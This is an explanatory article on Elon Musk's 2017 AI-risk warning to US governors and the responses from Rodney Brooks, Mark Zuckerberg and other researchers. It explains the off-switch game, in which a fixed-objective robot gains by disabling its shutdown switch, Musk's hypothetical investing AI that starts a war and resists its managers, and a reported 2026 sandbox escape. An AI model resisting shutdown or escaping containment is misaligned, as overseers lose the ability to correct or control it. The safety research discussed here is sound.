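# How Rodney Brooks and other AI researchers answered Elon Musk's 2017 warnings about AI

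## Musk's warning to the governors and his quarrel with Zuckerberg

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors that artificial intelligence (AI) threatened human civilization and that government should regulate it before a disaster instead of after one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people who give such warnings do not work in AI, and many other researchers objected for their own reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible, and Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Philosophers and computer scientists had already worked out the argument behind Musk's warning in far more detail than he gave the governors.

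Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so neither a plane crash nor a war that the world recovers from qualifies. When people apply the phrase to AI, they have in mind machines that did not exist in 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of tasks that people can, rather than one narrow task. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so AGI could still fall well short of it.

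The AI of mid-2017 was narrow. Programs had become good at recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating, and AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go. But Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* pointed out that week that a program that excelled at chess could not describe a chair. Today's chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject and write working software, did not exist.

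### The speech in Providence

Musk gave his warning at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada and the association's incoming chair, had invited him and interviewed him on stage before more than thirty governors. The Singju Post's full transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, shows that AI took up only a small part of the hour, most of which went to electric cars, solar power and rockets. Early on, Musk complained about regulations that outlive their purpose, such as old state rules that required someone carrying a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of a car.

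AI came up when Sandoval asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk first described what he saw as a larger danger than unemployment. He said that car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed some people but not society as a whole, so society could regulate them in its usual way. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years a regulatory agency is set up. But "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation," Musk said, "it's too late." He then turned to jobs, saying that robots would do everything better than people, himself included, and that he did not know what to do about it.

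He also argued that companies would not slow down by themselves, because a company whose competitor is racing to build AI has to race too or the competitor will "crush" it. Its shareholders will also ask why it is not moving faster. He said only a regulator can hold back "all the teams in the game" at once.

Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, asked how leaders should approach so large a problem. Musk cited AlphaGo's victories and robots that learned to walk within hours as evidence of how fast AI was progressing. He said the most dangerous thing was a "deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. As a hypothetical, he described an AI told to maximize the value of a share portfolio. It could buy defense stocks, bet against consumer stocks and start a war. To start the war, it could hack an airline's routing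 server, send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tip off the people below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk had in mind the Malaysian airliner that a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not believe an AI had caused that.

### The regulation Musk asked for

Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He told Musk he was surprised to hear him call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", and asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down".

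Musk proposed a "standard regulatory agency" that would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity", since the government at that point had none. Once the agency understood the situation, it would "put regulations in place to ensure public safety". He expected AI companies to protest that this would stifle innovation and drive the industry to China. He dismissed the objection on the grounds that Boeing is subject to aviation regulators and still builds its aircraft in the United States.

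Musk did not say what the eventual rules should contain. He came closest in his earlier answer to Sandoval, when he imagined regulators telling every company to pause until they were convinced that it was safe to proceed. Such a pause would go much further than gathering information. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quoted this passage, among others, at length on the day of the speech.

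Two and a half weeks later, on Tesla's earnings call of 2 August, Musk repeated the milder half of his request. He said that government should have "insight", which is "different from oversight", and should then decide what rules public safety needs. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and he did not mention a pause. He also complained of "straw man, hyperbole things" in the coverage. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes his remarks on this point in full.

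### The argument behind the warning

Musk had named a source for his fears three years earlier. On 3 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reported the remark at the time. Bostrom had already published the core of his reasoning in a paper, and Musk's investing machine helps illustrate it.

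Suppose a fund builds an AI with one goal, to make the portfolio worth as much as possible. This is a fixed objective, meaning that people write the goal in advance and the machine pursues it as written, even if it leaves something out. The objective serves the fund well while the machine can do little except pick shares. Then the machine becomes far more capable, able to predict how governments will react, break into computer systems and write messages that people believe.

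Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against relying on a machine's intelligence to make it see that money is not everything. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to reach ends, so a very intelligent machine could aim only to count grains of sand or maximize the number of paperclips. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones real machines will have, and Bostrom noted that it does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing.

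The fund's managers value peace, but they left it out of the objective because including it would have seemed absurd for a program that picks shares. The program therefore treats a war as one more way to move prices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the problem in general terms. When a system is optimizing a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

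The managers notice what is happening and try to switch the machine off. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so machines with very different goals are likely to pursue them. One such aim is to keep running. Another is to keep the present goal, because a machine with a new goal would no longer work for the old one. The investing machine does not have to fear death to resist the managers. Its only measure is the size of the portfolio, which ends up smaller if they switch it off or rewrite its objective, so a plan that includes blocking them scores higher than one that does not.

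*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this last step into a small mathematical model. Russell was one of its four authors, and the paper repeats his line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the model, a robot can carry out an action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to let it go ahead.

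In an invented example, a robot is certain that its action is worth 10 to a person, but it expects the person to stop it by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling its off switch. Suppose instead that the robot is unsure, with an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person can tell the good case from the bad one and stops only the bad one, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

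Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a positive incentive to let a rational person switch it off, while a robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. In their model, the robot resists because its objective is fixed, so they propose building machines that are unsure of their objectives and treat a person's attempt to switch them off as information about those objectives.

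How much damage this could do depends on how capable the system is. People can unplug a stock-picking program that goes wrong. But a superintelligence would be better than people at predicting how they might try to stop it, so they might not get a second attempt, and a mistake in its objective could then shape the future permanently. Musk's word "existential" applies in this sense.

### Musk's place in the field

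Musk was an entrepreneur, not an AI researcher. Up to 2017, he was involved in the field as a funder, a founder and a very outspoken commentator. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, he suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon" (Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I*).

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, for a worldwide program of research grants. Many leading AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and Musk presented the gift as agreement with them. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."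 According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk that Musk advised, most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics and law.

In December of the same year Musk helped to found OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. He co-chaired it with Sam Altman and was one of a group of donors who together committed $1 billion. Others did the research, led by Ilya Sutskever as research director. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described the AI systems of the day as "impressive but narrow", and wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Tesla also depended on machine learning for its self-driving features. When Musk told the governors that he had "exposure" to the most cutting-edge AI, he was claiming the knowledge of an owner and funder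 of such work.

### The exchange with Zuckerberg

On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions live on Facebook while smoking meat in his backyard in Palo Alto. He read out a question, quoted in Clifford's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, from a viewer who had watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear for the future. The viewer asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said that he was "really optimistic" about AI. He did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he thought that doing so was "pretty irresponsible".

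Zuckerberg defended AI by pointing to what it could do for people. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars," and he said the same of better diagnosis for the sick. He also acknowledged that any technology can be used for good or bad and that its builders need to be careful. Lui (2017) includes this qualification in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, but many retellings omit it.

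Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked for a well-argued blog post to win over skeptics, Musk said a movie on the subject was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the promise of AI in health care and self-driving cars. The post did not name Musk, but it mentioned that a paper by Facebook's researchers had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. Neither man had set out an argument about superintelligence.

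### The replies, July to September 2017

- **16 July.** François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher at Google, wrote on Twitter that AI worsens a few existing threats and that it was unclear whether it creates new ones, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*.
- **17 July.** Brooks rejected Musk's call at a robotics event at MIT, and so did Gil Pratt of Toyota and Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics, in the account of Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.
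- **The same week.** Discover published responses from the AI researchers Oren Etzioni, Toby Walsh, Fei-Fei Li and Raja Chatila and from the author Martin Ford.
- **19 July.** Hickenlooper was looking into what states could do about AI, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's warning sparks call for regulating artificial intelligence* (2017).
- **23 to 25 July.** Zuckerberg and Musk had their exchange.
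- **By 26 July.** Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, had told Wired that researchers' efforts to educate Musk had made no dent.
- **About the same time.** Andrew Ng, the former chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, advised people to worry about jobs before killer robots, an item in VentureBeat's *Musk and Zuck are missing the point*.
- **2 August.** Musk answered his critics on the Tesla earnings call.
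- **20 August.** Musk appeared on the same side as many people in the field: 116 signatories, among them the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, asked the United Nations for strict oversight of autonomous weapons, as Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, reported.
- **September.** Brooks published a long essay on the mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI.

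## Rodney Brooks's reply and his longer case

Rodney Brooks had worked in AI and robotics for just over forty years when he answered Musk. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed MIT's AI laboratory, and then its larger successor, from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and founded Rethink Robotics, whose robots worked beside people in factories. His reply to Musk drew heavily on his experience selling machines that had to work every day.

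At the MIT event on 17 July 2017, Brooks said that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", and that those who do know "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level", Axios reported. In an interview with the technology site TechCrunch that week, he identified them as Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees. This is the expertise argument, the claim that people can discount warnings about AI from those who do not do AI research. It does not apply to Russell, who did AI research and had given much the same warning.

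The interviewer objected that Musk wanted regulation early because he was talking about future machines. Brooks answered that he would change nothing yet because there was nothing to regulate, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. eTeknix's *Scientists Want Elon Musk to Stop Saying A.I. Will Doom Us All* also gives his reasoning, which was that a rule has to apply to something that exists. If Musk wanted regulation, Brooks said, it should start with the self-driving system in Tesla's cars. He asked what a driverless taxi should do if a 14-year-old passenger told it to turn the wrong way up a street, and whether the child should be riding in it.

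Brooks's retort about Tesla was a good one, since those cars were already on the road. But he did not answer Musk's central argument, that waiting until dangerous AI existed would be too late. His objection also did not apply to Musk's proposed first step, an agency that would only gather information.

### The exchange of 2014 and 2015

Brooks had made a similar case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay that the robotics site Robohub republished. He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought a machine would need both an intent to do harm and an understanding of people to be evil towards them, and that researchers were nowhere near building either. The Roomba, which he considered perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He wrote that, with spectacular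 luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in January 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not involve malice. A machine that plans very well towards a goal can treat people as resources or obstacles without hating them. Bensinger's example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. The software was good at trading, but its programmers had told it to do something they did not intend. The example shows that software can do harm without malice, though the loss was an ordinary one that a society can survive.

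They also disagreed about dates. Brooks had cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found experts no better than anyone else at predicting it, and he concluded that nobody knows when it will come. Yet shortly afterward he told everyone to relax because it was so far away. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review, commented that its findings were a reason to doubt claims that human-level AI is far away as well as claims that it is near. Bensinger added that it would be little comfort to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away.

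### Four predictions and the errors behind them

Brooks published his fullest statement, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, on 7 September 2017. Brooks (2017) sorted the talk about AI's future into four predictions:

- **Artificial general intelligence.** Brooks thought it possible in principle, but much further off than most pundits believed, and perhaps too hard for humans to work out.
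- **The Singularity.** This is the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself at a runaway pace. He compared belief in it to a religion.
- **Misaligned values.** Machines become superhuman at getting things done but do not share human values.
- **Evil machines.** They take a dislike to people and set out to destroy them, which he called "even wronger" than misaligned values.

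Musk's warning rests on the argument about misaligned values. In 2014 Brooks had written only about malevolent machines, so the new essay came much closer to addressing what Bostrom and Russell believed. He also now attributed the worry to researchers with "well known voices", which is hard to reconcile with his remark in July.

He blamed these predictions on seven errors. Two of them, misjudging how soon a technology will have an effect and using words such as "learn" too loosely, mostly explain why people overrate current AI. The other five relate more directly to existential risk.

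**Imagining magic.** Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it play films and display his own *Principia*, but he could not explain how it worked. He would not know its limits, and might suppose that it ran forever without recharging. Brooks thought people treated future AI the same way. When he doubted the danger, they told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be, which no evidence could refute.

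This is a fair complaint about anyone who gives AI unlimited powers, but Bostrom's argument requires only a machine much better than people at prediction and planning. A reader objected in the comments on the essay that people could use similar reasoning to dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there was data to support warming, whereas there was "no evidence at all that super intelligence machines are possible". But he had granted that AGI was possible in principle, and he gave no reason to think that human ability is the upper limit.

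**Performance and competence.** When a person does one task well, we assume that they have the general ability that usually goes with it. Brooks called the first performance and the second competence, and said that people wrongly make the same assumption about machines. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer any questions. Brooks had already used the distinction against fears of runaway AI in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He wrote that a program that labels a picture of a baby correctly might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

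The point weakens the case Musk made to the governors, which cited AlphaGo's victories as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. It is a much weaker objection to Bostrom and Russell, who asked what would happen if machines did become generally competent. The Frisbee example is also less convincing now, since an ordinary chatbot can answer those questions.

**Exponentials.** People see a few years of rapid growth and assume it will continue. Brooks had once done this himself, to impress sponsors. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256, because customers had no use for more. He argued that AI does not even have a regular process to drive it, such as the shrinking of transistors. Deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, was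 "an isolated event" that took thirty years and that nobody saw coming.

But if breakthroughs are isolated and unpredictable, nobody can be confident that the next one is far away. The next one had already come in June 2017, three months before the essay, when researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that made today's large language models possible. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing.

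**Hollywood scenarios.** Films often add one invention to a world that otherwise stays the same, as when the detective in *Blade Runner* calls an almost human robot from a pay phone. Brooks argued that a real superintelligence would not arrive by surprise. People would encounter annoying machines, then belligerent ones, before any murderous ones, and would use that experience to adjust both the machines and the world around them.

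Of the five errors, this one bears most on the danger itself, because it concerns how people might avert it. Averting it this way depends on progress being gradual, on weaker machines showing their faults openly, and on people fixing those faults instead of working around them. Bostrom doubted that progress would be gradual. As MIRI summarized his view, once AI can do good work in computer science, it can take over more and more of the work of improving AI, and superintelligence may follow AGI quickly.

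**Speed of deployment.** Brooks argued that new technology takes decades to reach most of the places where it could be useful. He pointed out that new factories still ran on a type of controller from 1968, programmed as if it were a set of electrical relays, and that Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain these controllers on the day he was writing. He called it a "nutty fantasy" that a machine making paperclips could seize the world's resources, since people would be handling the physical wiring for decades.

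That is an obstacle to a machine that needs factories, but Musk's investing machine needed only forged messages and a hacked server. Brooks himself noted that software costs almost nothing to deploy.

### Understanding a harm and avoiding it

Brooks's main argument against the fear of misaligned values was that any program clever enough to "subvert human society" in pursuit of a goal people had set for it would also understand "the ways in which it was causing problems".

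Russell replied in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that if the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, as Brooks supposes, then the goal must have left out something people value, as the investment fund's goal left out peace. The machine may predict the harm accurately and still have no reason to avoid it, because the problems, Russell wrote, "are none of its concern".

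Russell has the stronger argument here. Brooks may well be right that such a program would understand what it was doing, but his conclusion also assumes that a machine that understands a harm will avoid it. People often do so because they care about one another, but a fixed objective doesn't give a machine that care. Russell called the behavior inevitable, which is true only under the conditions he and Brooks had assumed, that the machine pursues a fixed objective and that the best plan for achieving it hurts people. His reply does not settle whether anyone will build such a machine.

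Brooks had another answer to Russell's side, which wanted mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. He thought this was a vain hope, since large teams cannot even prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He wrote that people had lived with horses for thousands of years, although horses are stronger and have desires of their own, and "we had not a single theorem about horses". This is good reason to think people can manage powerful agents without proofs. But people could always outwit horses, and with a superintelligence they would be in the horse's position. Russell compared that position to that of chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow it.

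### What the difficulty of making products shows

Brooks's remark about products rests on a view he repeated in 2018. "Having ideas is easy," he wrote in a passage the Arizona Daily Star quotes. "Turning them into reality is hard." By itself, this view supports the timing argument, the claim that machines as capable as humans are too far off to need attention now. A machine that is hard to build will arrive later, but it may be no safer.

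Difficulty could reduce the danger itself in two ways. People might never manage to build AGI, which Brooks thought was a serious possibility but did not claim to know. Or the work of turning a laboratory demonstration into a product might also make the technology controllable. Brooks came close to saying this about language models in January 2026, when he wrote that nobody can just release them as they come out of training, and that the companies able to control theirs will be the ones with usable products.

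This argument has some merit, because customers do not want software that ignores them. But they can only reject the faults they notice. The investing machine from Musk's speech would look like an excellent product as long as it only picked shares. If making AI reliable is as hard as Brooks says, making it reliably safe is hard too, which is a reason to start work on safety early.

### Programs that understand programs

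Brooks argued in 2017 that the Singularity was far off because programs could not understand code well enough to redesign themselves. He wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

This was a reasonable description of AI in 2017, but it was a poor sign of how far AI had to go. Within nine years, chatbots were writing working software, which is well beyond most students in the first month of a programming class.

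In his January 2026 review, Brooks credited coding assistants with "real progress". When he first tried ChatGPT, it had confidently given him nonexistent calls to Apple's software, and he found the newer tools much better. He described coding as a "high impact, but narrow use field", but it was the ability he had chosen to measure how far AI was from improving itself. AI's ability to write software does not prove that it will improve itself at a runaway pace, but his example no longer gives any reason to think that it won't.

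### The dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a set of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He attached dates so that people could, in his words, "hold me to whether I turn out to be right or wrong", and he promised to review the predictions every January until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had mostly erred by being too optimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored several more before their dates had arrived. The table compares his verdicts with an independent reading of what he predicted.

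| Prediction | Brooks's scoring | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 | Right about the date, doubtful on the wording |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Not a true miss, because remote staff help the cars | Too pessimistic by about seven years |
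| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early | Very likely right |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early | Very likely right |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house, deployed no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early | Very likely right |

The taxis are the most disputable case. By January 2025 the Google company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, Brooks admitted, "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He put such cases in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", because people still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. A power cut in December 2025 supports his objection. Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections across the city. The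 cars are also less flexible than human drivers about where they drop people off. But they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and most people would call that driverless.

Brooks's caution looks much better when compared with the car industry's promises. He kept a list of twenty predictions that executives were making about self-driving cars in 2017. Eighteen had reached their deadlines by January 2026, and by his count none of those had come true.

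Brooks got the date right for language models without knowing what was coming, as he readily says. But he had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning on a far larger scale. He marked himself down for expecting a conversational agent with a long-term memory by 2025. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) quotes his January 2024 warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Two years later, Brooks was describing a peak of hype and massive investment.

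Robots are Brooks's strongest subject. He has still seen no demonstration of a robot that can find its way around a cluttered home with steps, and he has called Musk's plan for humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell its humanoid robot to the public by the end of 2027. That deadline will soon test their disagreement.

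A "no earlier than" prediction can only fail if something happens too soon, so Brooks's predictions keep succeeding when robotics progresses slowly. His record is good evidence that machines that work among people and furniture take longer than their makers promise, but it is weaker evidence about existential risk. None of his 2018 predictions gave a date for programs that write software or do research, and AI advanced much faster in those areas than his 2017 essay had led readers to expect.

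## What other AI researchers objected to

Brooks explained himself at length, but most of the other researchers who objected in 2017 did so in a few sentences. They agreed that Musk was being alarmist. Domingos responded on Twitter with only the word "sigh", according to Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. In September John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, called talk of a coming superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible", according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*. But the researchers had different reasons for thinking Musk was wrong, and they disagreed about whether governments should start regulating AI.

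### The timing argument

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Discover that he had recently surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and that most of them thought machines as smart as humans were at least fifty years away. "So this is not a problem that needs immediate attention," he said.

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh collected answers in January and February 2017 from 200 people who had published at two leading AI conferences and from 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he put his questions to readers of the news site The Conversation, and 548 replied. Most of the questions were about which jobs machines might take over. In the last one, Walsh asked when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The term means a computer that can do most human professions at least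 as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI. The table shows the median answers.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50 percent | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90 percent | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

In his summary for Discover, Walsh rounded these figures up a little (2061 was 44 years away). He also left out the top row, where the typical expert gave a one-in-ten chance of such machines by the mid-2030s. A one-in-ten chance in less than twenty years is a good reason to start preparing.

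The exact years don't deserve much weight either. At about the same time, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent after 44 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, and the forecast reached 50 percent after 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their dates back. But a forecast that can shift by 77 years depending on how the question is framed is a poor basis for deciding to wait.

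Andrew Ng had made the same argument, jokingly comparing fear of superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was inaccurate, because companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

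The asteroid comparison makes the danger sound more certain than it is, because nobody can calculate when AGI will arrive the way astronomers can calculate a collision. But that uncertainty does not support Ng's argument, since AGI could come early as well as late. His case would be stronger if nobody could do useful safety work until AGI was close, but Walsh did not believe that. Although Walsh said the problem did not yet need attention, he told Discover that he was not too worried about superintelligence because "a healthy research community" was already working on safeguards and would probably have them ready in time.

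Some of that early work turned out to be useful. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, instead of on a goal programmers wrote in advance. Companies later used the method to train chatbots.

#### Waiting for a sign

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against waiting to prepare for AGI. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thought that people in this position are mostly afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to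 leave. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign of it until it existed, and that anyone who waited for a clear sign would start too late.

He also argued that experts are bad at sensing how close a breakthrough is, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

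Yudkowsky also answered researchers who, like Brooks, stressed how hard their work was. He argued that people at the front of a field always find the work hard, because nobody pays them to do the easy parts, even as their tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

Yudkowsky chose his historical cases to make a point, and he admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. The cases show that a confident "not soon" is unreliable, but they do not show that AGI was near. One reader who expected AGI later than he did replied that the lack of any sign of it in published research was still weak evidence that it was not near.

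Yudkowsky's best evidence came from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent, and they reached 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

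#### How the forecasts look in late 2026

In his survey paper, Walsh named three things that were still very hard for AI: handling objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made a similar point in a lecture that October. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017) imagined meeting AlphaGo at a party and finding that it could not say anything about the game it had just won.

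Chatbots have largely overcome two of Walsh's three obstacles. They now understand language well and have a good deal of common sense. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. The company's AI model Claude had helped to find the proof. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

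Machines are still much worse at physical work. That same month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Computers cannot yet do most human professions, so 2061 may still be right. But when Grace and colleagues repeated their question about every task with 2,778 researchers in 2023, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance had moved to 2047.

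Yudkowsky had predicted that shortly before AGI arrived, skeptics would still be pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about what the signs mean. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate in which he and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark disagreed about whether this was rogue AI or human error. But Yudkowsky overestimated people's fear of looking foolish. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

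Walsh has since spent more time on the subject himself. The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) announced a talk in October 2026 on his new book, *God AI*, which is about what to expect when machines outsmart us.

#### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

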